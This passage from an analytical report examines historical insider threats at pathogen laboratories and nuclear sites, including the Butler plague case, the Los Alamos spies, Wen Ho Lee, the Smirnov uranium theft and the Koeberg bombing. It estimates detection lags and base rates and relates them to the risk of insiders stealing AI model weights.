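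It is well established that NIH closed the laboratory and cited staff misconduct. The details about the punctured equipment are less certain because they come from an unnamed official and no court has examined them. Members of Congress from Maryland wrote to HHS and NIH to ask about the pause and reports of a potential exposure to Ebola, according to the Office of Rep. Elfreth. Two senators and a representative from the state later wrote again, worried that changes at the laboratory would weaken its work on new diseases (Office of Sen. Van Hollen, *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks, McClain Delaney Press Trump Administration*).

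If the official's account is right, the contractor found a way to use a dangerous pathogen against someone without removing any of it from the laboratory. An inventory would not have revealed this, and the contractor already had permission to be there. The delay is also worrying, because the incident happened in early March and Bhattacharya said he did not hear of it for weeks. An HHS spokesman said the department took "immediate action" once it found out, so the delay was probably in getting the news from the laboratory to the people in charge of it.

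### Thomas Butler's missing plague samples

Thomas Butler was chief of infectious diseases at the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center in Lubbock. In April 2002 he spent about ten days in Tanzania working on plague in human patients and brought cultures of the bacteria back to Texas. On January 13, 2003, fifteen months after the last anthrax letters, he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them that the vials were not missing and that he had destroyed them by accident.

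Butler's university was already investigating him over payments from two drug companies. *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005), the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes how the companies had paid for clinical studies at the university through contracts that sent half the money to the university and half directly to Butler. The university apparently did not know about his half until July 2002. On January 9, 2003, it wrote to tell him that a further investigation was about to begin, and he reported the missing vials four days later.

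Prosecutors first charged Butler with 15 offences involving plague bacteria, his statements to the FBI and his taxes. In August 2003 they added 54 more, arising from his contracts with the drug companies and with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. A jury heard all 69 charges together and reached the following verdicts.

| Charges | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
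| Contracts and fraud | 44 | 10 |
| Moving and shipping plague bacteria | 3 | 9 |
| Lying to FBI agents | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 |

The jury rejected most of the original case, including the charges that came directly from the alarm. Nobody proved that plague bacteria had been stolen, or that Butler had made up their disappearance. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI even though it knew about the timing of his report, which does look suspicious.

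All three plague convictions concerned a parcel that Butler sent to Tanzania in 2002. He had no export licence, broke the rules on transporting hazardous materials, and labelled the contents "laboratory materials". At his sentencing he told the United States District Court that the bacteria belonged to the Tanzanian government, that he had promised to return them after testing, and that they had arrived safely. He may well have had good intentions, but the appeal judges were not persuaded that he had misunderstood the rules. He had correctly shipped infectious or other dangerous goods more than 30 times in the 1990s, and a document in his office said that exporting plague bacteria required a permit.

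Butler could have faced up to 240 years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Is Sentenced Over Bioterror Scare* (2004). He also had to pay a $15,000 fine and about $38,700 in restitution to the university, and he agreed to retire and give up his medical licence. Malakoff reported in *Butler Gambles on Appeal* (2004) that the judge had taken seven years off a possible nine-year term. The appeal court upheld the convictions and the sentence in October 2005, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. By then Butler had served 19 months, according to Miller's *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case*.

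A jury convicted Butler of stealing money. Because he also worked with plague, someone compiling a list of dangerous laboratory insiders might misclassify him as malicious. In his handling of the bacteria he was at most reckless, because he knowingly broke shipping rules that protect the people who handle parcels. He should count toward a rate that covers any serious abuse of a trusted position, but not toward one meant to predict attacks with pathogens.

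The prosecution may also have made scientists more likely to keep searching for missing samples before telling anyone. Butler's defenders stressed that he had reported the missing vials voluntarily, and laboratories rely on scientists to come forward when their records don't add up.

### Qiu and Cheng in Winnipeg

Xiangguo Qiu and Keding Cheng, a married couple, were researchers at Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles some of the most dangerous viruses. More than 600 pages of government documents about them became public in 2024 as part of a parliamentary inquiry. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, according to the documents, the couple worked secretly with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The newspaper also reported that they supplied samples of the Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in March 2019.

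The two allegations should be judged separately. Laboratories often send each other pathogens for legitimate research. In 2024 the US authorities approved 231 transfers of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession they register and restrict, including 53 imports. Sending viruses to Wuhan would therefore count against Qiu and Cheng only if they lacked permission or misled the people who gave it. Secret work with a foreign army would be a serious breach of trust even if every shipment was properly authorized.

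The Washington Times also mentioned that some US intelligence agencies regard the Wuhan institute as a likely source of COVID-19. The shipment has no bearing on that question, because Ebola and Nipah belong to different virus families from the virus that causes COVID-19.

It is hard to judge how quickly the laboratory acted. At a Canadian parliamentary committee on April 29, 2024, a questioner complained of "a big gap" in the documents between a fact-finding report on the couple and the following July 5, and asked whether anyone had gathered more facts in that time (transcript at openparliament.ca, 2024). Without an answer, nobody outside the government can say how long the couple kept their access after the first serious suspicions.

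If the allegations are true, Qiu and Cheng were malicious insiders, and the only people in this section with ties to a foreign government. The case should be recorded as alleged espionage, because a parliamentary inquiry does not determine guilt as a trial does.

### How often criminals got pathogens from laboratories

Carus, who worked at the National Defense University, tried to find every publicly reported twentieth-century case in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent for illicit purposes. He first released the survey in 1998 and revised it in February 2001, a few months before the anthrax letters. He looked into 269 alleged cases and could confirm 180.

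The people involved acquired a pathogen or toxin in only 33 of those 180 cases, and in 21 of the 33 they used it or tried to. Terrorists were responsible for five of those 21 cases and ordinary criminals for 16. Carus classed another 137 cases as threats or hoaxes, and in the remaining ten the people had shown an interest and gone no further. Murder was the most common aim in the confirmed criminal cases (17 of 56), and in none of them was the aim mass murder. The Texas poisoning and the alleged sabotage at Fort Detrick fit this pattern, since both seem to have targeted people the attacker knew or worked with.

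The Sandia team's figure of 11 cases involving agents from legitimate collections evidently came from the February 2001 version. ProPublica reported that only three of those collections belonged to research or medical laboratories. If all 11 cases were among Carus's 33 confirmed acquisitions, legitimate collections supplied a third of the acquisitions, with research or medical laboratories supplying about one in eleven.

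Even the three laboratory cases may not involve insiders, because an outsider can steal from a laboratory or deceive it. Some outsiders have bought what they wanted. Carus mentions Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacist groups who bought plague bacteria and said he needed them for medical research. Investigators found no evidence of a worse purpose. Vetting laboratory staff would not stop a buyer like Harris, so that task falls to the suppliers who sell the cultures.

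Carus warned that his list was incomplete, and it probably misses laboratory insiders especially. He relied on open sources, and an employer who discovers that a technician has taken a culture has every reason to keep it quiet. He dated 153 of the 180 confirmed cases to the 1990s and saw an "explosion of interest" among criminals. Part of the increase may be real, but recent cases are also easier to find, and a large share of them were anthrax hoaxes. The survey gives a good idea of what kinds of people misuse biological agents, but it can't provide a rate of misuse among laboratory staff, because Carus did not count how many people worked in laboratories over the century.

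### Thefts, losses and releases

American laboratories that hold select agents must report every theft, loss or release to the Federal Select Agent Program. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. These figures, published in September 2025, are the latest annual counts in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The figures for 2019 were similar, with no thefts, 13 losses and 219 releases, according to Judicial Watch, a conservative group that obtained government records through a freedom of information request.

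The total of 273 releases covers any case in which a worker may have been exposed on the job, as well as any escape of an agent from the equipment meant to contain it. None of the releases in 2024 made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory.

An earlier Judicial Watch breakdown lists 193 releases, which matches the total reported for 2018. In 138 of them, someone handled an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar protective equipment. The rest involved 22 failures of personal protective equipment, ten needle sticks or similar exposures, nine spills, nine equipment failures, four escaped animals and one bite or scratch.

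Of the 193 releases, 127 came from organisations that are not registered to keep select agents, according to an official memo that Judicial Watch (2022) published. Many of these were probably hospital or public health laboratories testing samples from patients. A technician may grow bacteria from a blood sample on an open bench and learn only afterwards that they cause a disease such as brucellosis. The laboratory then has an exposure to report, but it was an accident, and the technician is not an insider in any useful sense.

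Losses are mostly a matter of record-keeping. The program defines a loss as a failure to account for an agent, so a vial that someone destroyed without recording it would count. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires laboratories to report a loss even if they later recover the material or identify the person responsible, so a vial found on the wrong shelf the next morning stays in the statistics. The FBI examined all eight losses reported for 2018 and found no link to a crime.

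Thefts may occur even when none are reported, because a laboratory can report only the thefts it notices. If Ivins did take spores from his flask, his institute would have had no theft to report in 2001.

The counts also miss some kinds of insider. The bacterium in the Texas pastries is not on the 2024 list of select agents, so the same crime today would not be counted. A deliberate puncture in a colleague's suit might be counted as a release if it led to an exposure, but probably under failures of protective equipment, where it would look like wear and tear. Butler's vials would count as a loss. If a scientist passed on samples with her employer's approval while hiding who else she works for, the transfer would not be recorded as a theft.

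## Spies in the nuclear weapons laboratories

Insiders at nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly taken information. The best-known cases come from Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. At least four people who worked there passed secrets to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Nobody identified any of them as a spy until years after the war, and the public did not hear of Seborer until 2019. Two later Los Alamos scientists, Wen Ho Lee and Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, pleaded guilty to offences involving nuclear secrets, though nobody has shown that either gave secrets to a foreign government.

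### Security at wartime Los Alamos

The Army chose the Los Alamos site partly for its isolation. Truslow (1973), in *Manhattan District History*, notes that the nearest town was some 16 miles away and that the laboratory stood on a mesa whose entrance was easy to control. Even the name Los Alamos was secret. According to Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, staff at first could travel beyond the local area or meet friends from outside the project only on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. From December 1943, censors read their mail.

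Security was looser inside the fence. The military usually told people only what they needed for their own work, but many of the scientists had worked under that rule on other war projects and thought it obstructed research. As a compromise, the laboratory told technicians and support workers only what their tasks required, but let "staff members", who had scientific degrees or equivalent training, attend a weekly colloquium. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium seemed to be the greatest hazard to military security, because regular attendance gave a scientist "a generally complete and accurate picture" of the laboratory's work. Speakers sometimes left out figures to limit the risk.

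The clearances arranged by the site's intelligence officer took a long time, so in September 1943 the laboratory began to supplement them, where necessary, by having its members vouch for one another's loyalty. Vouching is a poor defence against a spy whose colleagues like him. Bunn and Sagan warn managers about the "halo effect", the tendency to assume that well-liked employees are trustworthy.

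A person's political history did not reliably show whether they would spy either. David Hawkins, who handled security matters for the laboratory's staff and later wrote the first volume of its history, told Congress in 1950 that he had once belonged to the Communist Party. Nobody has shown that he gave away any secrets. All four of the known spies were communists or communist sympathisers, but so were many other young Americans and refugee scientists of the time.

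### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled Nazi Germany for Britain. He joined the British bomb program and came to Los Alamos in August 1944 as part of a British team of about twenty. The Americans relied on British assurances and did not investigate him themselves. British officials had received reports that he was a communist, but they wanted his skills and judged the risk acceptable.

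As a senior theoretical physicist, Fuchs could attend the colloquium and technical meetings across the laboratory. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, compares what the four spies could have known and concludes that Fuchs was by far the most damaging. Fuchs knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He had also helped design a uranium enrichment plant, so he was one of very few senior researchers who understood both the bomb and how the material for it was produced.

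Fuchs spied out of conviction and had already begun in Britain in 1941. He later told interrogators that he had divided his mind into two compartments so that he could be a sincere friend to colleagues while deceiving them. If that description is accurate, his behavior gave them few signs of the deception.

In 1949 American codebreakers read enough wartime Soviet intelligence cables to point investigators towards Klaus Fuchs, whose behaviour at work had not led to his detection. He confessed in January 1950. The detection lag was more than eight years from his first espionage and about five from his time at Los Alamos. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He served nine, then moved to East Germany and became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

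### Theodore Hall and David Greenglass

Hall was 18 when he arrived from Harvard in January 1944 to work as a junior scientist on the plutonium bomb, so investigators had little history to check. That autumn the laboratory lifted its restrictions on travel. In October Hall went on leave to New York, where he sought out Soviet contacts and volunteered information about the bomb. He later said he had feared what the United States might do after the war if no other country had the weapon.

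The decrypted cables led the FBI to Hall in 1950, about six years after he began spying. Agents questioned him the next year, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors could not use the cables in court without revealing that the United States had broken a Soviet code, so they never charged him. He later worked as a biologist in Britain.

Soviet intelligence tried to protect Hall even after the Cold War. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) explains that memoirs by former intelligence officers in the early 1990s described a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus", with details that did not fit Hall. Perseus never existed. The US government released the cables in 1995. Hall made a guarded admission in 1997 and died in 1999.

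Greenglass was an Army machinist in the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical skills assigned to the bomb project. He and his wife, Ruth, were young communists, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through her in late 1944. Greenglass knew far less physics than Fuchs or Hall, but he made models of bomb parts and gave the Soviet Union descriptions of them and a physical sample of one component.

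Soviet intelligence had sent the same courier, Harry Gold, to collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs confessed, investigators found Gold, who led them to Greenglass in June 1950, about five and a half years after Greenglass was recruited. Greenglass testified against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, and served nearly ten years of a 15-year sentence. The Rosenbergs, who had never worked at Los Alamos, were executed in 1953. Each person's punishment depended on who confessed, who cooperated and what evidence prosecutors could show a court, and had little to do with how much damage that person had done.

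### Oscar Seborer

Seborer was studying electrical engineering when he joined the Army in October 1942. The Army assigned him to the Special Engineer Detachment because of this training, and he came to Los Alamos in December 1944 to work as a technician on the bomb's electronics. His managers thought highly of him. In a May 1945 letter that Carr found, one asked for him back in a group where he would be "extremely valuable".

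Seborer's family had many links to the Communist Party and to people who worked for Soviet intelligence. Isidore Needleman, a lawyer and a university friend of his eldest brother, passed information from Seborer to the Soviet Union. In 1947 Soviet intelligence headquarters hoped to get Seborer back into Los Alamos. He applied for a civilian job there that May but withdrew a month later for unknown reasons.

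Seborer then worked on sonar for the Navy. In August 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk, but a loyalty board overturned the recommendation three weeks later. He moved to another Navy post, where an officer who had known him also reported him, and he resigned in June 1951. A month later he sailed for Europe with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They eventually settled in Moscow.

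The Navy's officers had flagged Oscar Seborer, who was a real spy, only because of his communist associations. According to Klehr and Haynes, the reviews had found no hint of espionage. The FBI learned of his spying from Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party. In late 1954 Needleman began trying to find out through party contacts what had happened to the Seborers, and a year later he told Childs that Oscar had given the Soviet Union the "formula" for the bomb.

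By then Seborer was out of the FBI's reach. The FBI could have pursued Needleman, but a vigorous investigation might have exposed Childs, one of its best sources. It never arrested anyone in the case. Seborer received a Soviet medal in 1964 and died in Moscow in 2015, four years before Klehr and Haynes named him.

What Seborer supplied remains unknown. *The New York Times* claimed in January 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three spies and had played a crucial part in the Soviet Union's rapid success. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, rejects this. He argues that Seborer would have understood a few electronic components well but known nothing about producing uranium or plutonium, and that his access was about as valuable as Greenglass's.

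Klehr and Haynes are less sure that Seborer's contribution was small. They think the medal implies that it had "some consequence", whereas Carr calls the medal fairly common. According to a 1947 Soviet message, Seborer's group "had hardly been used", although he may have supplied more to Soviet military intelligence before that group existed. Carr has the stronger argument about what Seborer could learn through his job, but it is less convincing as a limit on what he stole, because laboratory rules allowed safes to stay open while an authorised person watched them.

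| | Approximate time until investigators identified him | Public exposure | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 8 years | 1950 | 9 years in prison |
| Hall | 6 years | 1995 | None |
| Greenglass | 5½ years | 1950 | Nearly 10 years in prison |
| Seborer | 10 years | 2019 | None |

Codebreakers, a courier's confession and an informant exposed the four spies at Los Alamos. Security staff there identified none of them. These sources all depended on the spies' contacts with other people, so someone who had copied the same secrets and kept them at home might never have been discovered.

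### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). Historians agree that the spies helped, but nobody can know for certain how long the work would have taken without them.

In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet bomb program at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. His dates imply a gain of about one and a half to three and a half years.

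Evidence from Soviet scientists suggests that Fuchs mattered a great deal. Carr quotes Yuli Khariton, a leader of the Soviet program, who wrote that the whole Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs for the vast amount of information he provided. The first Soviet bomb also closely followed the American plutonium design.

The main reason to prefer a lower estimate is that the Soviet Union needed more than a design to make a bomb. It also had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. If the supply of uranium limited the pace, as Holloway emphasised, better information about the design would have saved less time than it seems to have. Soviet leaders also worried that the intelligence might be a deception, so their scientists repeated many of the calculations and experiments. The information was more useful because it came from several independent spies, and officials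 could compare their accounts.

These estimates cover the combined effect of the spies, including some who worked elsewhere, and cannot show how many months any one spy saved. Most of the gain probably came from Fuchs, so the number of insiders is a poor measure of the total harm they did.

### How many people worked at Los Alamos

To calculate a rate from these cases, we need to know how many people worked at the laboratory. Precise figures are hard to establish for the early period, partly because officials did much of their business orally and destroyed some records to keep secrets. The town's population is a poor substitute because it included children and people who only ran the town.

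Hawkins and colleagues report that the working population doubled about every nine months on average. The civilian payroll seems to have peaked at around 2,000 in 1945. That figure may leave out the soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment, who numbered perhaps 1,800 at Los Alamos by the end of the war, so a reasonable range for the peak is 2,000 to 4,000 people. Working backwards from that range at the reported growth rate gives the following rough headcounts.

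| Middle of the year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 300 | 600 |
| 1944 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 1945 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

On these assumptions, the workforce accumulated roughly 2,000 to 4,000 person-years between the laboratory's opening in April 1943 and the end of the war. The doubling rule doesn't hold for 1946, because many people left after the Japanese surrender. Some of the spies stayed into 1946, so an estimate that includes their postwar activity should also include the postwar workforce.

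These totals also count a typist, a machinist such as Greenglass and a theorist such as Fuchs equally, though their access was very different. The rate of spying among people with broad access should be calculated from the scientific staff who could attend the colloquium, which was a smaller group. Of the spies, only Fuchs and Hall clearly belonged to it.

### Wen Ho Lee

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer, joined Los Alamos in 1978 and worked mainly on computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In the mid-1990s, US officials came to believe that China had obtained secret information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, investigated and identified Lee as the main suspect. Los Alamos dismissed him in March 1999.

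Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving China information about the W88, or giving secrets to anyone else. But investigators searching his office and computer files found that he had moved a large collection of weapons programs and data from a secure network to a less secure one. He had also copied much of it onto portable tapes, several of which were missing. Most of the copying dated from 1993 and 1994, so it had gone unnoticed for about five years.

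In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, some of which carried a possible life sentence. He spent nine months in jail without bail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case for holding him weakened in August 2000, when an FBI agent admitted giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's behaviour.

Experts also disagreed about how sensitive the files were. A senior Los Alamos official testified that in the wrong hands they could change the global strategic balance. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, thought nearly all the information was already public. Many of the files had a lower security marking when Lee copied them, and officials classified them as secret only after his dismissal.

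In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling national defence information and agreed to answer questions about the tapes under oath. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. The judge, James Parker, sentenced him to the time he had already served, apologised for the way the government had kept him in custody, and said the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation".

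Many people believe the government wrongly suspected Lee, partly because of his ethnicity. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said Lee's Chinese ancestry was a major reason for singling him out. Many other offices and contractors also had information about the W88, and any of them might have been the source of a leak. An internal Justice Department review later criticised investigators for focusing on Lee too early. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks about him.

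Others regard Lee as at least a reckless insider. He had handled weapons secrets for years, and he had to get around the separation between the two networks to move the files. He deleted many of them in early 1999, after investigators had begun to question him. He said he had made the tapes to back up his work and had thrown the missing ones away. FBI agents searched a landfill for them but found none.

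The government suspected Lee of espionage without good evidence, but its investigation found a serious security breach, which he had admitted by the time the case ended. He should therefore be counted as a reckless insider rather than a spy. Any count of reckless insiders, however, depends on who gets investigated. John Deutch did something comparable when he kept secret files on insecure computers as CIA director, but he never stood trial, and President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001.

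### Repeated warnings

In June 1999, three months after Lee's dismissal, a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a report on security at the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The panel, chaired by former senator Warren Rudman, praised the laboratories' research but called the department a dysfunctional bureaucracy that could not reform itself.

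The report shows how much the department already knew about its security problems. Over about two decades, congressional investigators, outside panels and the department's own staff had produced more than a hundred reports on security and related problems. These repeatedly criticised the same failings, including weak control of foreign visitors, poor protection of computers and slow investigations of employees. New secretaries of energy announced reforms, but these often faded when the secretaries left. Some scientists and managers treated security rules as an obstacle imposed by people who did not understand research.

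The panel did not accept the most alarming claims about Chinese espionage. It complained that politicians and journalists had presented possible damage as probable disaster and ordinary bureaucratic confusion as conspiracy. This makes its criticism of the department more credible, since the panel was not trying to support the case against Lee. But the security weaknesses it listed do not show how many insiders exploited them.

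The panel recommended placing the weapons laboratories under a more independent agency, and in October 1999 Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, which began work in March 2000. That spring, before the new arrangements could have much effect, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives containing secret nuclear information were missing from a vault. Searchers found the drives behind a photocopier in June, but investigators could not be certain that nobody had copied them.

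### Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

Mascheroni, an Argentine-born American physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988. After losing his job he spent years trying to persuade Congress and others to support his ideas about laser fusion, and came to resent the government for ignoring them. His wife, Marjorie, still worked at the laboratory as a technical writer.

In 2008 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official contacted Mascheroni, who offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons, gave the agent a long document containing secret information, and asked for several hundred thousand dollars. The US government did not accuse Venezuela of involvement. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013. In January 2015, aged 79, he received a five-year prison sentence, and his wife received a year and a day.

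The supposed buyer worked for the FBI, so the detection lag in this case was close to zero and no secrets reached a foreign government through that channel. The operation also makes the case hard to count, because Mascheroni clearly intended to pass on secrets, but nobody knows whether he would have found a real buyer.

By 2008 he had been away from the laboratory for 20 years. Los Alamos had long since ended his access to its buildings and documents, but he still had the knowledge he gained there. A rate that counts people only while they hold access would leave him out, even though his earlier access made the offence possible.

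### Stolen designs and stolen model weights

None of these six people came under suspicion because a secret was missing. Nobody noticed that even the physical sample Greenglass took was gone. Copying model weights leaves nothing missing either, but a company has a better chance of noticing the copying. Fuchs could carry the most important things he knew in his head, whereas the weights of a large model fill very large files. Moving them off a company's computers takes time and creates traffic that security staff can limit and record.

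The difference is smaller for knowledge of how a model was built. Researchers can remember how they trained it, which methods failed and which shortcuts saved money. Like Mascheroni, they take that knowledge with them when they leave, and many move legitimately between competing companies. Controls on file transfers would do little to stop them from passing it on.

The loss of weapon designs or model weights is irreversible, even if the thief is convicted. Soviet scientists still knew what Fuchs had told them after his conviction, and other people would still have any copies they had made of a stolen model. Stolen weights may lose their commercial value faster than a warhead design, because developers keep producing better models. But if a model can help someone carry out an attack, it can still do so after a better model appears.

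Stolen model weights are in one respect a worse loss than a stolen bomb design, because they are a finished product that needs only suitable computers and people to run it. The Soviet Union still had years of work to do on uranium and plutonium after it obtained the bomb design. A thief can also test stolen weights immediately, while Soviet officials had to worry that their intelligence was false.

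An insider's rank matters less in the theft of AI model weights than it did at Los Alamos. Keeping technicians away from most of the science there limited what Seborer and Greenglass could give away, and Fuchs was dangerous because he understood so much. Someone who copies a complete set of weights does not need to understand how the model works. A junior engineer or a system administrator could therefore do as much damage as a leading researcher, if both could access the files. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting who can copy the weights, since most employees can use a model without having its files.

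Motive is harder to control. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, studied ten spies active between 1941 and 2001 and found that money had motivated seven of them. They worked with counterintelligence professionals to pick cases that illustrated a range of lessons, so the proportion is not a reliable guide to spies in general. At wartime Los Alamos, by contrast, political belief mattered most. Fuchs turned down a large payment in the United States. Greenglass accepted $500 from Gold, but he had agreed to spy before he received any money. Checks for debts or unexplained wealth would probably not have exposed Fuchs or Hall.

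Camp and Williams also found that seven of the ten obtained their information through their normal duties. The other three tried to get more access, which attracted the attention of colleagues and investigators. An AI company may likewise find it easier to spot an employee who requests unusual permissions than one who misuses permissions the job requires.

Hall's reasons for spying could appeal to some AI staff. An employee might believe it is dangerous for one company or country to control a very powerful model, and might give the weights to a rival or publish them. Such a person would not need to be recruited or paid. Publication would probably reveal the theft within hours, far sooner than any Los Alamos spy was detected, but other people could already have downloaded the weights by then.

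## Theft and sabotage at nuclear sites

The Los Alamos spies took information, but other nuclear insiders have taken uranium or damaged the plants where they worked. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They think insiders were also involved in the other thefts, because that material disappeared without anyone noticing.

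That inference is reasonable because an outsider would normally have to get past fences and guards, and a break-in is hard to miss. An unnoticed loss therefore suggests that the thief had authorized access. But the finding doesn't show how likely an insider is to steal, since insiders could commit every theft even if very few of them ever steal.

### Leonid Smirnov

Between May and September 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium from Luch, a research facility in Podolsk, near Moscow. It was enriched to 90 percent, which made it suitable for a bomb. Potter and Sokova (2002) call this the first case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons.

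Smirnov was a chemical engineer who had worked at Luch for more than 25 years. He weighed the uranium, accounted for it and gave it out to research teams, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. This work let him judge how much he could take unnoticed. The plant expected to lose some uranium in processing, and his thefts were small enough to pass as part of that loss. Nobody searched his bag, and the exits had no radiation detectors.

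Smirnov explained the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, published under the wrong first name as *Yuri Smirnov*. Inflation had made his salary nearly worthless, and he panicked. He read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and decided to take a similar amount. He hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, to buy a refrigerator and a stove and repair his apartment. He had no buyer, and planned to walk around Moscow dropping hints at company offices.

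The police caught Smirnov by accident. On his way to Moscow with the uranium, he stopped at the railway station to greet some neighbours, whom the police wanted for stealing batteries from a factory. Officers arrested the whole group and searched his bag. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* instead attributes the arrest to police suspicion that Smirnov himself had stolen equipment from Luch. In both versions, the police were looking for something other than uranium. The detection lag was only about five months, but the plant's own controls did not detect the theft. A court gave him three years' probation.

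Smirnov was a malicious insider because he stole for money, but he did not want to kill anyone. He knew that a bomb would take several times as much uranium as he had. He also told Frontline that he wouldn't have cared what a buyer did with the uranium.

### Other thefts and a foiled conspiracy

A more serious theft may have nearly happened six years later. In December 1998 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said it had stopped employees at a nuclear weapons site in the Chelyabinsk region from stealing 18.5 kg of weapons-usable material, about 12 times as much as Smirnov took. Several people were allegedly working together.

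The public evidence for this conspiracy is very limited. An official at Russia's nuclear ministry later confirmed that there had been a plot, but the FSB did not publicly identify the employees or the site, and no trial is publicly known. It is unclear exactly what the material was, how far the plan had gone and whether anyone had agreed to buy it. The FSB also had a reason to publicize a success. Potter and Sokova complained in 2002 that the trafficking cases of 1998 to 2001 had not been adequately analyzed. The conspiracy belongs in a list of possible cases, but the evidence is too weak to base a rate on it.

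Cooperation among several insiders is at least plausible. A Sandia study of major heists outside the nuclear industry found that conspiracies were more common than lone insiders. However, *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) cites a survey in which nuclear security experts generally considered a lone insider credible but not a conspiracy.

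Camp and Williams describe a conspiracy to divert valuable isotopes from Elektrokhimpribor, a Russian weapons plant. It involved the director of stable isotope production, the deputy head of finance, and engineers, chemists and technicians. Some colleagues knew about it and excused it, saying there was no other way to make money. The isotopes were not bomb material, but the case shows how much of a site's staff a profitable theft can draw in. A rule that two people must always be present offers little protection if both are taking part in the theft.

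It is hard to say how many other thefts there were. Between 1992 and 1994, authorities recovered weapons-usable material in at least seven clear cases that seemed to be linked to the former Soviet Union. A Russian account on the website of the American broadcaster PBS mentions about ten criminal cases involving nuclear theft over four years, including Smirnov's.

The number of times police have seized smuggled uranium is a poor guide to how many insiders have stolen it. In 2011 a former policeman carried a sample of highly enriched uranium into Chisinau, Moldova. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that this sample and two others, found over a span of more than a decade, appeared to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. One insider might have supplied all three, in which case counting one thief per seizure would triple the true number. The count would also miss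 any thief whose uranium never reached the police.

### Koeberg

Insiders have also sabotaged nuclear power plants. In December 1982, Rodney Wilkinson planted four bombs at the Koeberg plant, near Cape Town, for the African National Congress (ANC), a banned movement fighting apartheid.

Wilkinson had worked at Koeberg as a contractor and stolen blueprints of the plant, which he took to the ANC. Mac Maharaj, a senior member of the movement, suggested that he carry out the bombing himself, according to Daily Maverick. Koeberg hired him again three years after he left. His new job was to draw the pipework, which gave him access to the most sensitive areas.

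The bombs injured nobody but caused hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*. Wilkinson planted the last bomb on his final day at work. He had given notice months earlier, so his departure did not look suspicious. The authorities never identified him, and the public learned what he had done only 13 years later, when he and Heather Gray, who had supported him and then married him, told their story to Beresford (1995), in *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)*. By then apartheid had ended, and many South Africans regarded people like him as heroes.

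Wilkinson has said that he wanted to make a political statement and do as much damage as possible without hurting anyone. He admitted to Carrim, in *MK Special Operations Unit Project*, that his memory of the details may be unreliable, but the attack took place before the plant began operating, which supports his account. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (2015), an attack on a fully operating Koeberg could have spread radioactive material over a large populated area.

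Paul Semark, a senior executive at Koeberg, later claimed that the plant's managers had expected the ANC to attack before the nuclear fuel arrived, to limit loss of life. According to the Mail & Guardian, he said they had identified December 16 as the likely date. Wilkinson planted his last bomb on December 17. Semark's claim is less reliable because he made it after the attack, but if he was right, managers predicted the attack almost to the day while the plant was employing the attacker.

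### Ignalina and San Onofre

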